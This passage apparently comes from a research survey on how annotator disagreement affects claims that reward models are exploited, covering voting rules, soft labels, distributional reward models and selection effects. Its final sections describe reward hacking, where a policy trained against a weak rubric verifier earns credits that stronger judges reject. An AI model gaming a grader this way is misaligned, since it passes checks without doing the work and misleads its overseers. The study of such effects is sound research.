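If one in ten of the people with a single view marked the opposite verdict by mistake, the totals in the example would fall from 72 to 70 percent and from 48 to 46 percent. These mistakes would change the result by 2 points, while the way people break ties changes it by 24. Hiring more annotators would make the total more precise but wouldn't remove either effect.

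Researchers can't infer from forced votes alone which labels each annotator finds reasonable. A 60 percent vote for "worse" could mean that every annotator finds only one label reasonable, and for 60 percent of them that label is "worse". It could also mean that 20 percent find only "worse" reasonable and the other 80 percent accept both labels and choose at random. Researchers need response sets from at least some annotators to distinguish these cases. The decomposition also assumes that, on a given item, all annotators lapse at the same rate and break ties the same way. This is a simplification, since individual habits can be persistent.

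Guerdan and colleagues tested how this affects the choice of an LLM judge, using 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models. The usual method is to pick the model that agrees best with people's forced choices. Judges picked that way performed up to 31 percent worse than judges picked with response sets, though the gap may often be smaller. It arises because people and language models break ties differently. One model may accept the same verdicts as people but score lower because it chooses differently when both verdicts seem reasonable, while another may match people's forced choices for the wrong reasons.

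This matters for searches that use an LLM judge to confirm what they find. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, for instance, the judge must choose a winner every time, so some of the "errors" it identifies may be ties that the judge and the reward model broke in opposite directions.

If more than one verdict on an answer can be reasonable (rating indeterminacy), a vote against the answer isn't enough to make it an exploit. It is an exploit only if few careful people would find "better" a reasonable verdict on it. In the example, 60 percent of annotators find "better" reasonable, so answer A would not qualify even if 72 percent of forced-choice votes went against it.

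In the 2024 paper, a response is correct if it fits at least one reasonable interpretation of the task. The weak point is the word "reasonable", because a generous reader could find an interpretation to excuse almost any answer. Researchers can set a cut-off, such as the share of annotators who must accept the verdict, but the numbers don't determine where to set it, a choice Guerdan and colleagues call "a policy determination".

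### Better for whom?

Specifying the reader removes some of the indeterminacy. The short answer may be better for someone deciding whether to start running, and the long one may be better for a student. On the third view, every judgment of quality is relative to a reader, so "B is better" is incomplete without a reader specified.

This turns a dispute about taste into a claim that others can check. If someone reports that most adults in Britain who ask about exercise would prefer B, a new sample could prove them wrong. Xu, Santosh and Plank compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, in which researchers define the target population, recruit people to match it, and correct for under-represented groups. They also cite an analysis that found developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. Without that information, a reader can't tell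 whose preferences an exploit contradicts.

But people within a population disagree too, as the PluriHarms ratings showed, so specifying a group would leave most of the disagreement. Narrowing the population to a single user would remove disagreement between people, but then an answer that flatters the user would count as good whenever the user liked it. Defenders of this view can instead choose a larger group and add a rule for combining its members' preferences. The most familiar rule, majority vote, has two well-known problems.

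### A majority with no worst answer

The Marquis de Condorcet described the first in the eighteenth century. Suppose there are three answers to the exercise question. One is two plain sentences, one is a bulleted list and one is an essay. Annotators fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a quick answer | Sentences | List | Essay |
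| Wants coverage, easy to scan | List | Essay | Sentences |
| Wants detail, dislikes lists | Essay | Sentences | List |

Two of the three groups prefer the sentences to the list, two prefer the list to the essay, and two prefer the essay to the sentences. Each annotator has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Every answer beats one of the others and loses to one, so none is the worst.

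A reward model can't reproduce such a circle because its scores are numbers. If it scores the sentences above the list and the list above the essay, it also scores the sentences above the essay, although most people prefer the essay to the sentences. Any other order also contradicts the majority on at least one pair. Unless the reward model gives all three answers the same score, a search that compares every pair and treats the majority vote as correct will find an overrated answer. Retraining on that pair would only move the conflict to another pair.

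Datasets with two answers per prompt, like HelpSteer3-Preference, can't show how common these cycles are. A search that generates many answers to one prompt is more likely to run into them.

### A mild majority and a strongly affected minority

The second problem is that a vote counts people but not how much the outcome matters to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of users come from high-income families and find this a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each of them. The other 20 percent need the information to work out how they can afford college, and it is worth +20 to them. The average value is

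0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

Mentioning the grant does more good than harm, but annotators vote against it 80 to 20, so a reward model that scored it highly would appear faulty.

Even when annotators rate how strongly they prefer an answer, several slight preferences can outweigh one strong one. On the HelpSteer3-Preference scale, "much better" is 3 and "slightly better" is 1. If four annotators slightly prefer the answer that leaves out the grant and one thinks the answer that mentions it is much better, the average is (−4 + 3)/5 = −0.2, so the answer that mentions the grant still loses. The dataset's filter, which keeps only the three closest ratings, would also drop the rating from the one annotator who needed the information.

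Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training of a reward model combines such preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election under this rule, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For answers to a prompt, the equivalent is the average share of votes an answer wins against the alternatives:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ P(a beats b)

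where the sum runs over all n answers b, and an answer counts as winning half the time against itself. With unlimited data, and every pair equally likely to come up for comparison, the trained reward model ranks answers in exactly the order of their Borda counts.

This follows from how training works. The loss stops falling when the total wins the scores predict for each answer match the total annotators gave it, apart from a small adjustment that keeps the scores finite. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted wins, so an answer with a larger average share of wins must get a higher score. The formula doesn't use the reasons for those wins or how much they mattered to anyone.

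The Borda count agrees with the majority when there are only two answers, but it may not when there are three or more. Suppose 55 percent of people prefer Y to X, while 90 percent prefer X to a third answer, Z, and only 60 percent prefer Y to Z. Excluding comparisons of an answer with itself, X wins an average of 67.5 percent of the time and Y 57.5 percent, so the reward model scores X higher although most people prefer Y. Someone who compared X and Y directly would report X as overrated. But the training worked exactly as the theorem predicts, and the apparent fault arises because the model was trained by Borda count and tested by majority vote.

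The ranking can also depend on which other answers the developers collected. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three answers. When the third answer's share of the sampled answers rises from 2 to 4 percent, the other two swap places in the ranking, although nobody's preferences have changed. In another example, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. The medium summary wins about 50.3 percent of comparisons with each of the others, so it comes first by Borda count, but it comes last by average value.

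Ranking answers by average value may seem fairer than ranking them by votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings are the same if the hidden differences between people affect every answer in the same random way. The grant example doesn't meet this condition, because family income matters far more for one answer than for the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. For example, if the grant information were worth only +1 to low-income students, its average value would be −0.6 and the answer without it would be better by that standard, but everyone would vote exactly as before.

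Using average value would require measuring how much each answer matters to each person, and people could exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. So anyone writing an exploit report needs to specify both the population and whether they mean "most users prefer B" or "B does users more good on average", because votes that support the first claim may be no evidence for the second.

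### Who sets the standard

Someone has to choose the population, the voting rule and the cut-off for what is reasonable. On the fourth view, these choices determine quality in contested cases, so whoever makes them should do so openly and be accountable for them.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, argue that developers now leave much of this choice to annotators without examining how they make it. They call this freedom "alignment discretion" and compare it to the discretion of judges, who must also apply broad principles to particular cases. In their main example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. An answer could aim to be accurate, refer the user to a doctor or calm the user's fears. An annotator who puts accuracy first may prefer an answer that lists possible illnesses, while one who puts calm first may prefer a reassuring answer that never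 mentions them. Neither has misread anything, and a vote between them would rank the principles without anyone having discussed the ranking.

Buyl and colleagues measured discretion in two datasets about safety, Anthropic's comparisons on harmlessness and PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from a public exercise in writing rules for chatbots and had GPT-4o decide, for each principle, which of two answers followed it better or whether neither did. They sorted the pairs into three kinds:

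- In a consensus, at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- In a conflict, principles favour different answers.
- In indifference, no principle favours either answer.

The principles conflicted on 15 to 20 percent of pairs. Where they agreed on the better answer, annotators still chose the other one 28.9 percent of the time in Anthropic's data and 14 to 20 percent of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on whether they judged safety, helpfulness or overall preference. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary.

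That word is too strong for some of them. A single principle can create a consensus if the other 20 are indifferent, and an annotator may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. The 28.9 percent is also only slightly above the 24 percent of pairs on which a single annotator would miss the majority view in the earlier illustration. Buyl and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4o had to use its own discretion to decide whether an answer followed a principle such as "reject cruelty". When they tested GPT-4o as an annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1 percent of the time, largely because the consensus consisted of its own judgments.

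They also worked out which principles each annotator or model tended to favour when principles conflicted. On Anthropic's data, three commercial language models, including GPT-4o, ranked between 35 and 53 percent of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human annotators. A random ranking would reverse about half of the pairs. If researchers let an LLM judge confirm exploits, the judge's priorities become the standard in close cases, even though nobody chose those priorities.

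Under this fourth view, someone who reports an exploit claims that an answer falls short of a standard adopted by a named person or organisation, and that the reward model scored it above an answer that meets the standard better. This claim can be true even if most annotators like the answer. For example, the policy for an AI college adviser might require it to mention financial aid whenever cost could affect a student's choice. An answer that left out the Pell Grant would be worse by that standard, even if 80 percent of annotators preferred it.

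Critics may say that this lets developers define quality however they like. A company that profits from long conversations could adopt a policy favouring long answers, and its reward model's bias towards padding would no longer count as a fault. But a published policy gives outsiders something definite to criticise, while an unpublished one influences the labels anyway. If a developer's policy were to answer short factual questions briefly unless the user asks for more, the long exercise answer would not meet it, however the five annotators voted. The two who preferred that answer could still object, but they would be disagreeing with the policy.

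## What changes when labels keep the disagreement?

Researchers can train a reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each answer, instead of only on which answer won. For the exercise pair, they could record that 60 percent preferred the short answer, B. This is a soft label, while a hard label records only that B won. Hard labels make a 51 percent preference and a 99 percent preference look identical, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) links to poor calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if, for example, people choose an answer about 60 percent of the time when the model gives it a 60 percent chance of being preferred.

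### Training on the split

If s is the share of annotators who prefer A, the loss for a pair becomes

loss = −s · log P(A beats B) − (1 − s) · log P(B beats A)

At the current scores, 5 for A and 3 for B, the loss is 0.4 × 0.13 + 0.6 × 2.13, or about 1.33. It is lowest when the model gives A a 40 percent chance, which puts B's score about 0.4 above A's. Training on the hard label also lowers A's score, but the loss keeps falling as B's lead grows, so the model could end up giving B as high a probability as it used to give A.

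Training can preserve the split by using individual votes instead of a fraction. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares soft labels with single votes drawn in proportion to the split, and the two have the same training objective on average. Five separate votes on the exercise pair therefore serve the same purpose as one soft label. The disagreement is lost only if someone takes a majority vote or filters out the unusual ratings first.

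*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes another limitation of a single score. It can express disagreement only by bringing the scores of two answers closer together, but nearly identical answers also get close scores. A gap of zero might mean that nobody sees a difference, or that half of people strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other.

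### A score with a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores across annotators instead of a single score. In the version that Zhang and colleagues propose, the scores for an answer follow a normal distribution, and the model predicts its mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between the scores that an annotator would give two answers is then distributed as

r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

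The first term is the mean of the difference and the second is its variance. The correlation ρ is included because someone who likes one answer will usually like a similar one too. During training, Zhang and colleagues set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

They then count a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The table shows the resulting predictions for two pairs in which both answers have the same average score.

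| Verdict | Difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 | Difference has a standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0.1% | 23% |
| A slightly better | 16% | 17% |
| Tie | 68% | 20% |
| B slightly better | 16% | 17% |
| B significantly better | 0.1% | 23% |

A single-score model would give both pairs a gap of zero. Training fits the distributional model's predicted shares as closely as possible to the annotators' verdicts.

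Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can tell when people disagree. They counted a pair of answers as contested if each answer had an annotator who significantly preferred it. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random contested pair as more contested than a random pair annotators agreed on, so guessing gives 0.5. For models that give each answer a single score, they treated a small gap between the two scores as a sign of disagreement. They also tested a model that predicts the distribution of annotators' ratings on a 1-to-5 scale.

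| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
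| Mean and variance, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Spread over ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The single-score models detected contested pairs no better than chance. Training on every vote didn't improve detection, but it made the Bradley-Terry model less confident overall. On MultiPref, the average probability it gave the answer it scored higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67 where annotators agreed on a winner, and from 0.66 to 0.58 where most of them called a tie.

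The new distributional models scored a modest 0.58 to 0.65 at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. At 0.65, a model ranks a contested pair above an agreed one about 13 times in 20. That could help researchers decide which pairs need more votes, but it can't replace the votes. The test may understate what the models learned, because a unanimous vote of three or four annotators can hide real disagreement.

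LLM judges are no better at recognizing disagreement. Zhang and colleagues ran a widely used judging prompt on MultiPref, and the judge named a winner on 73.1 percent of pairs where annotators agreed and 73.8 percent of pairs where they diverged. On HelpSteer2 it named a winner less often when annotators diverged (57.3 percent, against 64.6 when they agreed), but the rate was 65.0 percent for the pairs with the strongest disagreement.

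The judge also tended to favor compliance. On diverging pairs in which one answer complied with a doubtful request and the other refused, it chose the compliant answer 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. Zhang and colleagues then used their rating-based model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply, and the benchmark's judge preferred the compliant answer every time. If a search used that judge to confirm its findings, a reward model that preferred the refusals would appear to be wrong in all 21 cases, even though people disagree about them.

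### Does accuracy suffer?

Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model was as accurate as the best single-score model on both datasets. The earlier method was much less accurate. It ignored ties and the strength of preferences, and it treated the two answers' scores as independent.

Fang and colleagues address a different weakness in these models. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves the predicted votes unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine how large the spread is. Their remedy is to add two fixed points, or anchors, by asking whether each answer is above a low threshold τ₁ and above a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores for the proportions above each threshold, then

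σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84 percent of annotators would place an answer above the low threshold and 50 percent above the high one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. If the 84 percent rises to 98 percent, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation falls to about 1.

In the experiments, the anchor labels came from another reward model or an LLM judge instead of annotators, so the learned spread may not match the spread of human opinion. The anchors did improve accuracy. For 3-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer3, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 79.4 percent with soft labels alone to between 79.9 and 83.8 percent with anchors. On PPE-Preference, which tests agreement with human preferences, it rose from 60.9 percent to between 61.4 and 63.0 percent.

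The same study compares soft and hard labels in ordinary Bradley-Terry models. When trained on HelpSteer3, models with soft labels were more accurate on both benchmarks. When trained on MultiPref, they were more accurate on PPE-Preference (59.3 percent against 57.1) but less accurate on RewardBench (71.7 against 75.9).

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the normal distribution with a probability for each whole-number rating from 1 to 9, which it reads from the probabilities a language model gives to the nine digits. The chance that one answer beats another is the chance that its rating is higher:

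P(A beats B) = Σ p_A(i) · p_B(j), summed over all ratings with i > j

This method was 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points more accurate than the usual Bradley-Terry loss with the same 32-billion-parameter language model. But the training data recorded only one preferred answer per pair, so a wide spread shows that the model is unsure, not necessarily that people disagree.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, go further and let the distribution take any shape, including one with several peaks. In HelpSteer2, about 24 percent of answers received both low and high helpfulness ratings, and a normal distribution would put its peak between the two groups of ratings. The model produced several peaks for 63.2 percent of these answers, but also for 37.6 percent of answers whose ratings were at most one point apart, so several peaks are weak evidence of disagreement. The model's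 average accuracy was 66.2 percent, compared with 62.3 percent for a single-score model trained on the same data.

Overall, keeping the disagreement seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all if the method is good. It improves calibration more reliably than accuracy. Better calibration is also the main benefit of human soft labels in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), a study of classifiers.

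### How many people prefer the other answer?

Soft labels also suggest a better way to state an exploit claim. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines a reward model's target as the fraction of users who prefer one answer to the other. An exploit report would then estimate what fraction of a stated population prefers the comparison answer, and a vote would be a small sample from that population.

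Suppose that, before seeing any votes on the exercise pair, we treat every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely (a uniform prior). If k of n annotators then prefer B, the updated distribution for the share is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The table shows the results for several vote counts.

| Annotators who prefer B | Probability that most people prefer B | 95% range for the share who prefer B |
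|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.69 | 19% to 93% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.94 | 40% to 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.66 | 22% to 88% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.89 | 36% to 96% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.98 | 54% to 100% |
| 60 of 100 | 0.98 | 50% to 69% |

After a vote of three to two for B, there is still about a one in three chance that most people prefer A, the long answer. A vote of five to none or 60 to 40 for B makes that very unlikely. After the unanimous vote, almost everyone may prefer B, but the 60 to 40 vote shows that a large minority prefers A.

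The uniform prior favors claims that an answer exploits the reward model, because it makes a 95 percent consensus as likely as an even split. In MultiPref, on average only 63 percent of annotators sided with the majority, according to Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. If we start as though eight earlier votes had split evenly, the probability that most people prefer B is 0.60 when three of five new votes favor B and 0.91 when all five do.

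### What a wide search will find by chance

The figures above apply to a pair that researchers chose before seeing its votes. In a search, researchers usually find many candidate pairs and report the ones where the votes go most strongly against the reward model. Suppose they find 1,000 pairs in which the reward model scores one answer higher, but people are evenly split on every pair. If three annotators judge each pair, at least two of them will prefer the lower-scored answer on about 500 pairs, and all three will on about 125. The researchers could then report 125 unanimously confirmed exploits, even though there is no pair on which most people prefer the lower-scored answer.

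In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), many annotators judged the safety of chatbot conversations, and about a quarter of the conversations received similar numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. With three to five annotators, even unanimous labels may be unreliable, according to the study.

Selecting the most extreme results makes them look stronger than they are, which is called the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) includes a simple case in which a change makes a system worse by an amount e, and random measurement error has a standard deviation of e. If someone accepts the change only when it appears to help, they will overestimate its effect by about 1.53e on average in the accepted cases, so the harmful change will look like an improvement of about 0.53e.

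A real search will usually also turn up some bad answers. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 high-scoring answers are plainly bad. For each of these, 95 percent of people prefer the comparison answer, while people are evenly split on the other 950 pairs. The table shows how many of each kind would pass different tests.

| Test | Plainly bad answers that pass (of 50) | Evenly split pairs that pass (of 950) |
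|---|---|---|
| At least two of three annotators prefer the comparison answer | 50 | 475 |
| All three prefer it | 43 | 119 |
| All three, then at least four of five new annotators | 42 | 22 |
| All three, then all five new annotators | 33 | 4 |

Without the second round, 119 of the 162 answers that every first-round annotator voted against would be ones on which annotators in general are evenly split. On average, new annotators would vote against the 162 answers only 62 percent of the time.

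### Protecting a search against chance

Fresh annotators are the most useful remedy, provided that researchers count only the new votes when confirming a find. Adding them to the old votes would keep the chance error that helped get the pair selected. The second round also needs few votes because it covers only the selected pairs. In the example, three votes on every pair and five more on each of the 162 finds take 3,810 votes, while eight votes on every pair would take 8,000.

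The second round should also use many annotators. If the same three people judge every pair, a taste they share can affect the whole set of finds. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), many more annotators were needed when simulations tracked annotators' habits across items. For one comparison on the DICES safety dataset, the ideal number rose from 40 to 100.

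Researchers should also fix the number of votes and the threshold in advance. If they ask three people about an evenly split pair, and ask two more only when the first vote doesn't confirm the exploit, the chance of a majority against the answer at either stage is 59 percent. It would be 50 percent if they always stopped at three.

A tie option helps when people are split because they see little difference between the answers. If 80 percent of people would call a pair a tie and 10 percent would prefer each answer, the chance that at least two of three annotators vote for the comparison answer is about 3 percent. If the undecided had to choose at random, that chance would rise to 50 percent. A tie option doesn't help when people have strong opposing preferences.

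LLM judges may rarely use a tie option. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of answers and called 3.9 percent of them ties. When it scored the same answers separately from 0 to 100, it gave equal scores to 59.8 percent of the pairs. Some of the extra preferences in the direct comparisons were justified, since those comparisons led to better choices. But when a judge doesn't call a tie, that is weak evidence that people would see a difference.

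Good average performance doesn't protect a judge from selection effects either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveys research that uses a predictive model both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefits. In 47 percent of the papers surveyed, researchers defended their estimates by citing the model's accuracy. The study shows that neither accuracy nor calibration rules out false gains.

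Finally, researchers can have annotators judge the search's pairs alongside randomly chosen pairs with similar gaps in the reward model's scores, without telling them which are which. In the mixed example, three annotators would unanimously reject the higher-scored answer in about 16 percent of the search's pairs. If they did the same in 12 percent of the random pairs, the search would have added only about 4 percentage points.

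### The wrong order or too much confidence

A pair of answers that splits people evenly can still show that a reward model is overconfident, for example if the model gives one answer an 88 percent chance of being preferred. If 95 percent of people prefer the other answer, the model has ranked the two in the wrong order.

The five votes on the exercise pair are better evidence that the model's confidence is wrong than that its ranking is wrong, because they fit the 88 percent forecast badly but leave doubt about which answer most people prefer. Widely used reward models also have confidence faults. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, Zhang and colleagues found that Skywork 27B assigned an average probability of 0.76 to the answer it scored higher, not far below the 0.84 it assigned when annotators agreed on a winner.

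The two faults need different fixes. An answer that nearly everyone rejects can safely be added to the training data as the rejected answer in a pair. When annotators are divided over a pair, a hard label might make the model overconfident in the other direction, while a soft label would reduce the score gap to match the vote.

How much harm a confidence fault does depends on how developers use the score. In reinforcement learning with the standard penalty for drifting from the starting model, ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

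e^(gap/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 1, a gap of 2 makes the long answer 7.4 times as likely relative to the short one as it was before training. A gap of 0.1 makes it only 1.1 times as likely. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order, so the long answer wins whether its lead is 2 points or 0.1.

Fang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models trained on soft labels and on hard labels performed about equally well in best-of-n sampling, but in reinforcement learning the hard-label version soon led to reward hacking. They used another reward model as the reference standard, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have judged the answers.

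### When reward models disagree with each other

Researchers often train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Disagreement among the models differs from disagreement among people. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) calculates the two separately, the first from the variation among trained models and the second from the variation among annotators' scores for the same item.

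Disagreement among reward models can be high when disagreement among annotators is low, and vice versa. Several reward models might all prefer the long exercise answer by 2 points, even though people are divided, because the models learned the same habit from similar data. The same models might give very different scores to gibberish that every annotator would reject. More training data should reduce the disagreement among models, but it won't make people who want different things agree. So when Bukharin and colleagues find answers on which reward models disagree, only annotators can show whether people disagree about them too.

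Halpern and colleagues build a set of reward models whose disagreements are meant to match those among people. If 60 percent of annotators prefer B, then models with 60 percent of the total weight should score B higher. The researchers add one model at a time, training each on the errors that the earlier ones left. In their tests, two to four models usually matched the vote shares better than any single model could if it had to pick one winner for every pair. That comparison is weak, since a single Bradley-Terry model can also express a 60 percent preference through a small gap in scores. The more distinctive advantage is that each model in the set has its own consistent ranking, so developers can train a separate chatbot on each one and let users choose.

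### Cost, small samples and noise

The obvious objection to all of this is the cost of collecting several votes per pair. For training, one vote per pair may be enough. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained LLM judges to predict the share of people who prefer B. With single votes, the judge reports a probability p and earns the reward

1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the annotator chose B and 0 if not. If 60 percent of people prefer B, always reporting 0.6 costs the judge 0.24 on average, while always reporting 1 costs 0.40. The judge therefore does best by reporting the true share, even though it never sees more than one vote on a pair.

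With the same total number of votes, 50,000 pairs with one vote each gave better results than 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. For one of the language models tested, the mean squared error was 0.076 with single votes and 0.097 with ten. The two groups also used different training methods, so the number of votes per pair may not fully explain the difference. The votes came from a language model playing randomly chosen personas, so the result still needs testing with people.

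Synthetic votes of this kind save money. Padmakumar and colleagues asked a language model for ten votes on each training pair and used the split to estimate how contested the pair was. On prompts with more than one good answer, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and human estimates of the vote rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The test had only 150 pairs, and three annotators supplied the estimates by guessing how ten people would vote.

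Votes from language models shouldn't be counted as if they came from separate people. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) discusses how shared errors can make a large panel of judges equivalent to only a few independent ones. By the usual formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of c are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent judges. If c is 0.5, 32 judges are equivalent to about two.

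Another objection is that three to five votes give a poor estimate of the true share. Halpern and colleagues show that even a perfect set of reward models will appear to make errors on such data, because the recorded shares are inaccurate. For a true share p and n votes, the average squared error is p(1 − p)/n. With a true share of 60 percent and five votes, the recorded share is typically off by about 22 percentage points. These errors largely cancel out in training over thousands of pairs, but not for a single exploit claim.

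The number of votes needed per item depends on the purpose. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used sentence pairs with 100 votes each and trained classifiers on smaller samples of those votes. About 10 votes per item captured most of the improvement in matching the overall split, but learning which items divide people took 20 to 50. Kohli also tested label smoothing, which needs no extra votes and makes every label slightly less certain. It was much worse at identifying disputed items, with a correlation of at most 0.49 with human disagreement, against 0.64 for soft labels. This is because label smoothing adds the same doubt to clear cases as to contested ones.

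The hardest objection to answer is that soft labels count careless votes as real opinions. If one vote in ten is a coin toss, a pair on which every careful annotator prefers B will show about 95 percent support for B, while an evenly split pair will still show 50 percent. Random noise makes clear cases look slightly contested, but on average it doesn't turn a real dispute into a consensus. Researchers who know the rate of careless votes can correct for it.

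Showing annotators some items twice is one way to estimate that rate. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares this with checking annotators against an expert and finds that repeated items work better in a wide range of conditions, especially when preferences are close to evenly split. This makes sense because a careful annotator may well disagree with the expert on a divided pair. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses statistics to separate the sources of disagreement. In its data on whether one sentence follows from another, stable differences between annotators mattered more than item difficulty, though some variation was random.

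Carelessness can be systematic. An annotator who skims may always choose the longer answer, and would then appear perfectly consistent on repeated items. If many annotators do the same, the soft label will strongly favor the longer answer, and the votes alone won't distinguish that preference from a considered one.

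## Do rubrics make low quality easier to establish?

A rubric makes careless judging easier to catch. A person or an LLM judges an answer on each weighted criterion separately, so anyone who doubts the total score can see which criteria produced it. If the judge reports that the answer mentions heart disease, for example, a reader can check that against the answer.

### From criteria to a score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train language models directly on rubric scores, without a reward model. They score an answer as

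score = (Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe things a good answer does. The second covers those with negative weights, which describe faults, and it gives credit for avoiding them.

Suppose a rubric for the exercise question gives 2 points each for mentioning heart health, mood, sleep and bone strength, and 1 point for making no false claim. A short, correct answer that mentions heart health and mood gets 5 of 9 points, or 0.56. A long answer that mentions all four benefits but adds that exercise cures every kind of diabetes gets 8 of 9, or 0.89.

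People who applied this rubric would rarely disagree about which answer scores higher, because the long answer leads by 3 points and a mistake on any one criterion changes a score by at most 2. But the result depends on the weights. If the criterion about false claims were worth 5 points instead of 1, the short answer would win 9 to 8. We can't tell from the answers whether one that makes a false claim about diabetes should lose 1 point or 5.

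Equal weights don't avoid the problem, since the long answer would still win by four criteria to three. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that under equal weights several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one, and overlapping criteria can credit the same thing more than once.

Experts can set the weights instead. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts wrote the criteria and gave each a whole-number weight between −10 and 10. An independent expert then reviewed each rubric, and the experts agreed on the validity of 93.9 percent of the criteria. That rate is high, but it doesn't measure how often two experts would write the same list or leave out the same things, because the second expert was reviewing an existing list.

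### When the checker is too generous

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether training on rubric scores leads to reward hacking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric from a large, automatically generated collection. During training, an LLM judge called the verifier checked the model's answers against the rubric criteria. The verifier was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others.

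The reference standard was a panel of three more capable models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel checked the same answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training. Because the criteria and weights are identical, any gap between the panel's score and the verifier's comes from differences in how they checked the answers.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the verifier credited and had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

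exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

Under the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

The rate could rise because the model earned more false credits, or only because it earned fewer real ones as it stopped improving. Both probably happened under the weak verifier, since its scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written criteria, the medical model trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 but fell to 0.277 late in training, while the one trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

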